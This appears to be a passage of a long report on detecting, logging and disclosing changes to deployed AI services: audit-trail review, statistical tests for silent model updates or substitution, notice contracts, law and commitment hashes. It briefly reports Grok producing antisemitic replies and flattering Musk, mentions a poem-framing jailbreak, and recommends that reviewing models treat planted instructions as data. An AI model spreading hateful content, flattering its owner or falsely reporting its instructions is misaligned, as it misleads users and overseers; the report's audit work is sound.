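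Another way to save time is review by exception, in which software picks out unusual entries and people read only those. PIC/S accepts this approach for audit trails. The software might flag an entry if its author has never changed that component before, if the change had fewer tests than usual, or if someone used the emergency route. But it can only apply rules that somebody thought of, and a rule about sycophancy scores would not have helped OpenAI, which had no such scores at the time.

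PIC/S therefore wants inspectors to check that firms choose some audit trails for review at random and others by risk. If software flags 300 of the 6,000 entries and the company adds 300 at random from the rest, the reviewers need 50 hours a month instead of 500. As with sampled answers, the random 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty entry if 1 per cent of the unflagged entries are faulty.

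Instead of fixed rules, an AI model could do the first reading of each change. Anthropic tried this on the code changes that had caused the Claude Code bug in March 2026. With access to all the relevant code, its automated reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Opus 4.7 also wasn't released until six days after Anthropic fixed the bug.

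False alarms matter because harmful changes are rare. Suppose 6 of the month's 6,000 changes are harmful, and a model catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 305 changes, of which only about five would be harmful. People would have far less to read, but with so many false alarms they might start to skim again. The model would also miss about one harmful change a month.

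Drug regulators have not settled how far to trust such tools. The draft Annex 11 from PIC/S encourages firms to use tools in audit-trail reviews. Under the draft Annex 22, however, firms should not use large language models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Many commenters on the draft opposed a blanket ban, according to Paris, and EMA planned a workshop in June 2026 on whether to judge each use by its risk instead. Pharmaceutical Online reported that Annex 22 was still under revision in late November.

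For now, an AI company should let a model add entries to the reviewers' pile but never remove any, and should draw the random sample without using the model. The model should treat the text of an entry as data, because an author could write instructions to the model in the reason field. The company should also record which version of the model read each entry, and test every new version on past faults before relying on it.

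## Detecting a change from outside, without the log

Customers and researchers usually can't see a company's log, so they have to look for changes in the model's answers. They rarely have better evidence, because a backend fingerprint is an unreliable sign of an update and companies don't generally label answers with a version that outsiders can verify.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, by giving them the same questions on eight tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime, was prime. On this task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

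Critics argued that some of the declines came from the scoring method, and the study's figures support this. In June, GPT-4 called almost every number composite (not prime). It correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the composite numbers but 2.4 per cent of the primes, so its score depended mainly on the proportion of primes in the test.

The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and only four in June, so the newer version was evidently not following this instruction. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0, a gap of 9 points, compared with 33 points when the instruction was included.

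On the programming task, an answer counted as correct only if the whole output ran without editing and passed the tests. A model version that put correct code inside formatting marks would fail, although a person could easily copy the code out.

GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, and a business that ran the model's code automatically would have had a problem. But the lower scores are weak evidence that the model had become less capable. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so the study measured the effects of a known change rather than uncovering a hidden one.

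### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) avoided the scoring problem in *Model Equality Testing* by testing only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system, not whether the answers were right.

1. The tester chooses some prompts. In the main experiments there were 25, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a reference, such as a copy of the model on their own computer, and ten from the service, using the same settings.
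3. Software compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
4. It averages these counts over three kinds of pair and computes

D = (average within the reference) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average between the two).

D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If both sets come from the same system, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, so D is close to zero.

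Suppose someone asks the telephone company's support chat when a bill must be paid. The reference gives "due on Monday" and "due by Monday", and the service gives "payable by Friday" and "payable on Friday". Counting each word as a token, the two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two service answers. The four mixed pairs match in 0, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 0.5, so D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

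To set a threshold, the tester draws two sets of answers from the reference alone, computes D, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. At the 5 per cent level, the test raises an alarm if the service's D is higher than 95 per cent of those values. If reference answers are scarce, the tester can instead shuffle the existing answers between the two sets and recompute D each time.

In the example, the only two other ways to split the four answers into pairs give D = 0 and D = −3. The real split gives the highest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so four answers are far too few to show a change. With ten answers on each side, there are 92,378 possible splits.

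In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models with a hidden watermark or lower-precision weights. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a change many users would not mind.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each service offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers had a reliable reference. They tested at the 1 per cent significance level and flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the model. Eleven of the 31 were flagged. Each audit with one set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

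Perplexity's services failed every test. Its version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. A failure could still have an innocent cause, such as a wrongly implemented sampling setting. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

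### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

A system's answers can vary even if nobody has changed anything. Much of this variation comes from random sampling. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the token with the highest score, but the scores can shift slightly between identical requests.

One cause is rounding. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Identical requests can also reach different chips or slightly different software. As with compressed weights, a tiny shift can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then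 differ.

Checking whether answers match exactly is useless for detecting a change. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several services with random sampling switched off. No service's answers all matched those from the same model on the researchers' own machines.

Even statistical tests can flag this variation as a change. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran the same models on two types of Nvidia chip. Model Equality Testing, set to give false alarms in 5 per cent of trials, flagged a difference in up to 14 per cent. It also flagged one company's Mistral model in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, it flagged the model in 21 per cent of trials.

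A tester monitoring a service should collect the first set of answers over several days and at different hours. A set collected only at night might miss the effects of heavy traffic. The date can also affect the answers if the harness inserts it into the system prompt.

### Looking for a cheaper model

A company that resells a model can save money by secretly using a smaller or compressed one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to catch this and found that most work poorly on text alone. Classifiers trained to recognise each model's style were right about 50 per cent of the time when distinguishing compressed models from the originals, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals little more than its family, and a system prompt can make it give a false name.

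They also found that Model Equality Testing detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues had reported much better results, so the test's detection rate probably depends on the model and the method of compression. The test did better on larger models, but it did no better than chance when the service sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed version.

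Zhu and colleagues designed a test that is harder for a dishonest service to recognise, because it sends ordinary questions and asks each one only once. For each of 100 questions, the tester also collects 100 answers from a local copy of the model. Software then ranks the 101 answers to each question by how unlikely their words are according to the local copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers bunch near one end, something is different.

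The researchers varied the share of requests going to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the test's power across those shares. The average was 86 to 90 per cent for hidden system prompts that removed safety limits, 39 to 64 per cent for 4-bit compression, and only 5 to 13 per cent for 8-bit compression. The method needs a copy of the model, so it can't test closed models such as Claude or GPT.

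A customer may also want to know how many requests go to the wrong model. The method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for random numbers, because models are bad at choosing randomly and each has its own habits. A tester first samples the promised model and likely substitutes, then measures how often each gives an answer that would be unusual for the promised model. If these rates are a for the promised model and q for the substitute, and the service's rate is f, the share of substituted requests is about

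(f − a) / (q − a).

In an invented example, unusual answers make up 5 per cent of the promised model's output, 65 per cent of the substitute's and 23 per cent of the service's. The substitute's share of the service's answers is then (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 30 per cent. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues detected substitution at that level 85 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of tests. These figures cover only pairs of models that the method could tell apart well enough. The estimated share was accurate to within four percentage points if the tester had already sampled the substitute.

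Honest services can also fail such tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and other settings, usually without documenting them, so a difference from a single reference may reflect these settings rather than a substituted model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers and flagged one that claimed to offer GPT-5. It warns that a pass shouldn't count as certification, since the result applies only to the samples tested.

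### Testing every hour

These tests suit occasional audits. To catch a change on the day it happens, a tester needs a test cheap enough to repeat constantly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one for services that return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and records the logarithms of these probabilities. The tester repeats this several times, averages the figure for each token, and compares the averages with earlier ones.

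One letter is enough because training or compression usually alters most of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its response to every prompt. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models, some with a single step of extra training. They measured each method by the chance that it would give a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

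They then monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Almost all affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. When asked about some earlier cases, two providers did not reply and two said they could not share details, so most of the 37 remain unexplained. The method works only on services that return probabilities, which were just 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

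*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature close to zero, the system picks each about half the time, and a tiny change in the model breaks the tie. If one token's score rises by 0.01, its odds at a temperature of 1 go from even to 1.01 to 1, a shift nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become exp(0.01 / 0.001), or about 22,000 to 1.

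To find such prompts, the tester sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. The researchers found at least one on 78 per cent of 131 services. In controlled tests, using five prompts with three answers each scored 0.9 on the same measure, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year.

Over 23 days, daily checks of 53 services found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

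### Eighteen false alarms a year

A daily test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm on one day in 20, or 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 times a year, even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79 per cent. If the true false-alarm rate were 14 per cent, as in the comparison of two chips, there would be about 50 false alarms a year.

Real changes are much rarer. The 37 suspected changes in 2025 work out to 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, about 19 in 20 alarms from a daily test would be false, even if the test caught every real change.

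The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Using 0.05 / 365, or about 0.00014, keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues made the same correction when they tested a service with three sets of prompts. But a test at a stricter level misses more changes. If a real change has an 80 per cent chance of triggering the test on any one day at the 5 per cent level, it has about a 12 per cent chance at the corrected level. Restoring the 80 per cent chance takes more than three times as many answers. A tester who uses shuffling also needs at least 7,300 shuffles, because 1,000 can't produce a result as rare as one in 7,300.

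Another remedy is to wait for several positive results in a row. The table assumes that the change lasts at least a week and that each day's result is independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the change within a week |
|---|---|---|
| One positive result at the 5% level | 18 | Over 99% |
| Two in a row | 0.9 | 99% |
| Three in a row | 0.05 | 87% |
| One positive result at the corrected level | 0.05 | 61% |

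Requiring three alarms in a row looks better than the Bonferroni correction, but it can't catch a change that lasts less than three days, such as the 16-hour Grok update of July 2025. The daily results also may not be independent. If the tester compares every day's answers with the same saved set, and that set is unusual, false alarms can occur several days in a row. The Bonferroni correction still holds in that case.

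The tests of tied prompts used a similar rule. Three answers to one tied prompt all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens for all five prompts on the same day only about once in 1,000 days. The researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. The hourly tests of 189 services would have raised about 83,000 false alarms a year at the 5 per cent level, so the researchers required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

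A tester can also add up the evidence over time. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, represent the evidence as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each new batch of answers that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, no strategy can expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check as often as they like and raise an alarm at 20 units. If a change multiplied the money by 1.5 each day, the alarm would come on the eighth day.

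The researchers tried this test, with a score for toxic language, on models whose safety training they had partly undone. It caught almost 80 per cent of even the smallest changes, with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. A tester can set it to ignore changes below a chosen size. But each new batch needs answers from the old version, so a customer who has lost access to that version will need a large stock of saved answers.

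### What the answers can't reveal

None of these tests can identify who made a change or why. They also can't reliably distinguish a new system prompt from new weights, because both alter the probabilities of the next token. The 2025 study of probabilities did not address how to separate changes to a model from changes to its servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) likewise concludes that an outsider can't tell directly whether a change to a closed service was made to the model or to the system around it.

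A test can easily miss a change that affects only some topics. If a safety filter starts blocking questions about one medicine, the response to the test input "x" stays the same. Averages can also hide changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown. In one experiment, a single overall score would have missed a change that was concentrated in particular tendencies.

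Changes that reach only some users are just as hard to detect. When the telephone company moved 5 per cent of its customers to support-8, a researcher with one account would probably have seen only the old model. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 would at first have affected only about two answers in a sample of 250. Even in its worst hour, it affected less than a fifth of requests, and Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a fifth were affected.

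What a test can detect also depends on which product the tester uses. Most of these tests call a model through the developer API, so they would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, which were in the harness. A tester would have had to use Claude Code itself to find them.

A provider could also recognise test prompts and answer them with the old model. A request for one token after the letter "x" is easy to spot, although Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider more than an undisclosed update would. Providers can make testing harder without meaning to hide anything. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

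Contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or ban competing uses so broadly that the ban could cover benchmarking. A researcher should read those terms before starting months of automated tests.

### Using the tests alongside a log

Outside tests are most useful when someone can compare their alarms with the log. At a company that makes 200 changes a day, a dated alarm could narrow an investigation from the month's 6,000 entries to the few hundred made just before it. Those entries would show who made each change, why, and to which component, which the test can't show.

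If the log has no entry near the date of a well-confirmed alarm, the company should look for an unlogged change, such as a supplier's update or an engineer bypassing the release system. If there is an entry but no alarm, the change may have been harmless or the test may have missed it, so the company shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the change was safe.

The company can run the same tests on its own service, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. Hourly checks would cost a few dollars a year per model, far less than having an engineer investigate one complaint. The checks should run from an ordinary customer account, outside the control of the engineers who make changes, because a test that shares software with the stamping system could share its faults.

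Customers who depend on a particular model can save a few hundred dated answers to their own typical questions, along with the settings they used. Unlike a standard set of Wikipedia passages, these questions cover the topics the customer cares about. If the service later seems worse, the customer can repeat the questions, compare the new answers with the old ones, and give the company a date range to check against its log.

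## Telling users, customers and authorities

Customers would need fewer outside tests if companies told them what had changed. A company with a good log already has most of this information, but it can't publish the log as it is, because the entries contain staff names, costs and sometimes the workings of safety filters. Users, business customers and authorities also need different information. An occasional chatbot user needs a list of changes to check after an odd answer. A business that has built a product on the model needs notice before a change so that it has time to test. An authority needs the full record, including the parts the company would prefer not to publish.

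From entry 1052, in which the telephone company lowered its chat's reasoning effort, the company could prepare three notices.

| Audience | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The public | On the day | What may be different, and why |
| Business customers | Weeks before | The new setting, results for each type of question, and a test version |
| Authorities | On request, or at once if someone could be harmed | The whole entry, including names, costs and the failed trial |

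The public notice could read: "Since 24 November, our chat has spent less time on questions about a single bill. Answers should arrive sooner, and the change cuts our costs. In tests, the share of correct answers fell from 92.4 to 92.1 per cent." A customer can understand this without knowing what reasoning effort is.

### A chance to test first

Suppose a small mobile company sells plans on the telephone company's network and offers the same support chat under its own name. When Amina Okafor changed the deadline for disputing a bill from 30 days to 60, the new deadline was correct for the telephone company. If the smaller company still allows only 30 days, the edit made its chat give customers the wrong deadline, and the telephone company's tests would not have revealed the error.

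The EU's draft Annex 11 addresses this problem in its clause on contracts for releasing and testing new versions. Under the draft, a drug firm remains fully responsible for a system that a service provider runs for it, so the contract should also cover incident reports, supplier audits, help during inspections, and how the firm keeps control of its data if it leaves. But the draft doesn't set a notice period or specify what happens if a new version fails the firm's tests. A contract for an AI service should settle both, perhaps along these lines.

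| Change | Notice | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | 30 days | Old and new versions side by side; the customer can keep the old one for another 60 days if its tests fail |
| System prompt, defaults or handling of context | 10 days | A test version with the new text or setting |
| Serving software | On the day | The provider's own results |
| Urgent safety fix | Within an hour afterwards | The customer tests the fix once it is live |

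The notice period has to be long enough for the customer to test the change and fix any problems. If the customer needs 860 tasks to detect a three-point drop, and its staff take three minutes to check each new answer, the checking takes 43 hours, more than a working week for one person. Google promises two weeks' notice before it redirects a "latest" alias, which would leave only a few days for fixes.

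### What four companies tell people

A fixed model version gives business customers some of this protection without a special contract, because they choose when to switch. Anthropic makes a firmer promise about fixed versions than Google, and OpenAI offers both snapshots and aliases. In its 2025 developer documentation, xAI also distinguished dated model names, which it said would not change, from names that follow the latest version.

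The protection ends when the provider retires the model. Anthropic's policy has been to give developers at least 60 days' notice. People who use a chatbot through an app can get much less. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained.

Few companies publish their chatbots' system prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their deployed chatbots. OpenAI and Google were among those that did not. Seven months earlier, the institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had also named Anthropic and xAI as the two that did.

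For coding tools, the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic are reversed. The prompts for OpenAI's Codex are public, and Willison (2026) used them to work out how a new feature kept the model working towards a goal. Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code, so someone who read every prompt on its website in April 2026 would not have found the length limits that made the tool worse. xAI released the code of its coding tool, Grok Build, in July 2026, including the main prompt, but as a single upload with no history of earlier changes (Willison, 2026).

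Anthropic publishes only part of what the model receives, even for its chatbot. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Updates to the published prompt don't apply to the API, where developers supply their own prompts.

The published part can still be informative. Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The new prompt had a long section forbidding the model to reproduce lyrics. This section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The new prompt also dropped rules against encouraging users to keep chatting, according to an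 AI-written summary of the differences. Readers could see both changes but had to guess the reasons for them.

Willison's software now checks Anthropic's pages daily and saves each change. An outside copy like this is useful because a company can rearrange its own website. The Future of Life Institute counted three entries for the model Haiku 4.5 in its June evidence, while Willison described two in September, after Anthropic had reorganised the pages. One of them may have miscounted, or an entry may have disappeared. Willison's copy can't confirm the dates of older prompts, because it takes those dates from Anthropic.

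Release notes have the opposite problem because there are so many. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026), a page that collects such notices, listed 990 for Anthropic's products by 3 December. By then, Claude Code had gone from version 2.1.68, at the time of the effort change in March, to 2.1.335, or about one version number a day. Anthropic's *Versionshinweise*, the German edition of its release notes, lists separate pages for the API, the apps and the system prompts. A company could help by adding a single page that lists, in date order, every change in any product that could alter the model's answers.

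Companies can also withhold basic facts about their models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gave OpenAI, Google and xAI no points for information about the model, a category that includes the kinds of input it accepts. A list of changes is less useful to readers who don't know what the model was like before.

### Checking xAI's published prompts

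xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edit of May 2025. Neowin (2025) called this a first for a leading AI company, although Anthropic had published its prompts since August 2024. The later changes in Grok's behaviour make it possible to check how complete xAI's public collection has been.

| Date | What changed | What the collection contained |
|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | Grok posted antisemitic replies | Not the instruction about offending people that xAI later blamed |
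| Mid-July 2025 | xAI stopped Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own | The new instructions, in dated updates |
| November 2025 | Grok praised Musk extravagantly on X | An update from three days earlier that didn't explain the praise |
| January 2026 | X restricted Grok's editing of photographs of real people | No update after December 2025, as of early June 2026 |

In the first case, the published prompts misled an expert. On 10 July, Willison guessed that the cause was two published lines, one of which allowed politically incorrect claims. Two days later, xAI blamed different instructions. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that their line about offending people who are politically correct was nowhere in the published history. xAI updated the collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes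 live. That would have helped only if the software had published the complete text, including the old instructions that other code had added.

The second case is the best evidence in xAI's favour. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, and had picked up the name "MechaHitler" from a search for its own surname. xAI announced that it had changed the prompts, and Willison found matching updates for both problems, including a later edit that added the words "even when asked".

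In November, Grok's answers to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the latest published update included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs. The private chatbot's answers favored James, so the cause seems to have been specific to the version on X. It could have been an unpublished instruction, training or the posts Grok was reading. The January restrictions may have been in a filter, so the lack of a published update doesn't prove that xAI failed to publish a prompt change.

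The collection also does not cover every product. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing instructions for characters including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The Future of Life Institute's list of the prompts xAI had published does not include personas.

Outsiders can sometimes show that a published prompt is incomplete, as Willison did after xAI quoted the missing line, but they can't confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. Asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions is unreliable, because its answer may include false instructions or omit real ones. When a user got Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, to print a prompt, Willison noted that the text might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

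A tester could also run the published prompt on the same model through the API and use a statistical test to compare the answers with the app's. If they differed, the cause might be an unpublished tool description or a different temperature. A match wouldn't rule out an extra instruction about a topic the test didn't cover. To verify the prompt, outsiders would need each response to include the prompt's hash, along with evidence, such as hardware attestation, that the software adding the hash recorded it correctly.

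### What the law requires after a release

Most current AI law concerns new models, dangerous uses and serious accidents. An ordinary prompt edit, such as the correction in entry 1048, rarely triggers a duty to tell anyone.

| Rules | When they apply | Must the company record an ordinary prompt edit? | Must it report one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Probably, if the edit is relevant to how the system works | No, unless a serious incident follows |
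| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Not clearly | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | The prompt belongs in a report on the model | Usually not until the next update of that report |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No | No |

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on records, but they apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lives, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs are meant to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, but they don't have to contain the old and new text of every prompt. The technical documentation is closer to a change log, because it must be kept up to date and describe relevant changes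 over the system's life. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years.

If an employer's software received a new instruction to favour applicants without career breaks, the software's provider should document the edit. If the edit also affected the system's compliance and the original assessment had not allowed for it, it would count as a substantial modification, and the provider would have to reassess the system.

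These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the regulation took effect on 27 July. According to Garrigues, another law firm, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the Act won't take full effect until 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to describe a change as small.

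The telephone company's support chat is probably not high-risk. The company has to make clear to customers that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to tell them that it has edited the prompt.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give information to businesses that build on their models. Both duties concern the model, so they may not cover a prompt edit in one app.

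The EU's code of practice for these providers goes further. Measure 7.1 of its safety chapter requires companies to report to the AI Office how they intend the model to behave, including by "providing the system prompt". Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined to sign. OpenAI and Google have therefore agreed to give a regulator system prompts that they don't publish.

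But the report describes the model at only one point in time. A company has to update it early if a change materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, for instance because further training has made the model more capable. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 lasted 16 hours and could have started and ended between two reports. The wording also refers to "the system prompt", although a chatbot may have several.

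California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models, and its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase and leaves each large developer to explain how it decides. A company could count a major prompt change, but is unlikely to count one that only updates a billing deadline.

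Under SB 53, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. One kind of incident is an unauthorised change to a model's weights that causes death or injury. The person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 did not change the weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so xAI would probably not have had to report the edit even if the law had been in force.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Neither duty covers an ordinary prompt edit. Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028. Until a law covers smaller changes, customers who want notice of them will have to require it in their contracts.

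### Reasons for keeping a change quiet

The best argument for secrecy is that announcing a defence against misuse can reveal the attack it blocks. Suppose a provider discovers that users can get instructions for making a poison by asking for them as a poem, and adds a filter to stop this. If the rollout takes two weeks, as one of Anthropic's did in 2025, anyone who reads about the filter could use the trick on servers that don't have it yet. The trick may also work on other companies' models.

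Some defences can still work after they are published. Anthropic's published rule on song lyrics mentions people who paste in a song one line at a time and call it their own, which might teach some readers the trick. Anthropic evidently accepted that risk. Publishing a filter's exact threshold is harder to do safely.

Companies can also claim that a prompt is a trade secret. A rival could copy months of work on phrasing instructions, and a new line about a feature might reveal an unannounced product. The argument is weaker for prompts, because users can often extract them from the chatbot. xAI has licensed its published prompts for others to reuse. Details of training methods or routing rules are harder to extract and may be worth more to a competitor.

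Neither argument justifies hiding that a change took place. The provider can announce a change to a safety filter the same day, name the affected products and say when it will publish the details. SB 53 takes a similar approach to the documents it requires. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

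When a change is meant to prevent misuse, the provider could wait to publish the details until 30 days after the change reaches the last server. Someone other than the author of the change should approve the delay, and the details should be published automatically unless that person extends the delay and gives a reason. An authority could receive the full text on the first day. Users would still have to wait for an explanation, so the notice should describe the harmless requests that the change might block.

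### Publishing a hash now and the text later

A company that delays publishing the text has time to rewrite it first. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of the text on the day of the change.

1. The company takes the exact text of the change and a long random number, r, and computes C = H(r, text).
2. It publishes C straight away, with the log entry's number and the date on which it will reveal the text. Outside witnesses sign the log that contains C.
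3. On that date, it publishes r and the text. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with C.

As with a confidential threshold in the log, the random number stops outsiders from guessing the text.

The toy hash from the Merkle tree example shows what a real hash has to do. Suppose the company lowers a filter's threshold to 0.60, writes this as 60, and picks 41 as its random number. It computes 3 × 41 + 7 × 60 = 543 and publishes the last two digits, 43. A month later it reveals 41 and 60, and the same calculation gives 43 again.

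But the company could have claimed that the new threshold was 0.70 by revealing 51 as the random number, because 3 × 51 + 7 × 70 = 643, which also ends in 43. Every possible threshold has a random number that gives 43, so an outsider can't use the hash to work out the threshold or to hold the company to the original one. With SHA-256 and a long random number, outsiders still have no practical way to find the text, and the company has no known way to find a second text with the same hash.

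A matching hash proves that the company had fixed the text by the date it published C, but not that the servers ever used that text. To connect the text to what the servers used, the company can use C as the filter's hash in the manifest. Once the text is public, a customer who saved a stamped answer could then check that the manifest for that answer included C. This check still relies on the stamping software to report the right version.

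The company could also prepare several texts, publish a hash for each and later reveal only the most flattering. Giving each log entry exactly one hash prevents this, provided that outsiders check for entries whose text was never revealed. If the company regrets the text it chose, it can still refuse to reveal it or say that it has lost the random number. An authority or outside custodian that holds a sealed copy of both from the first day can reveal the text without the company's help.

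## Inspecting the log, and how well inspection has worked for drug makers

An authority that asks for a company's log may get an edited copy. The FDA's warning letter *Divi's Laboratories Ltd. (Unit II)* (13 April 2017) describes such a case at a plant near Visakhapatnam, India, that makes active ingredients for drugs. On a visit in late 2016, FDA investigators asked for the audit trails of every chromatography system the plant used to test drugs for the US market. Divi's supplied Excel spreadsheets instead of direct exports from the software. The spreadsheets contained highlighting and inconsistent date formats, and had no timestamps.

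The investigators and their supervisor explained at least twice that they needed the originals. Divi's said it could not provide them and gave no reasonable explanation. It also handed over only some of the records requested from its research laboratories, and the investigators found at least one requested record shredded in the trash. Under US law, a drug can count as adulterated if its maker refuses or limits an inspection, so the FDA could act on the refusal alone.

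Some of the plant's systems had almost no history to export, because Divi's had switched on their audit trails only the day before the inspection. The investigators also found that staff had set the software to ignore peaks during four periods of an impurity test, so any impurity that left the column in those periods would have been missing from the result. A change log can similarly omit events if someone sets it to ignore certain kinds, so an inspector should read the log's settings too.

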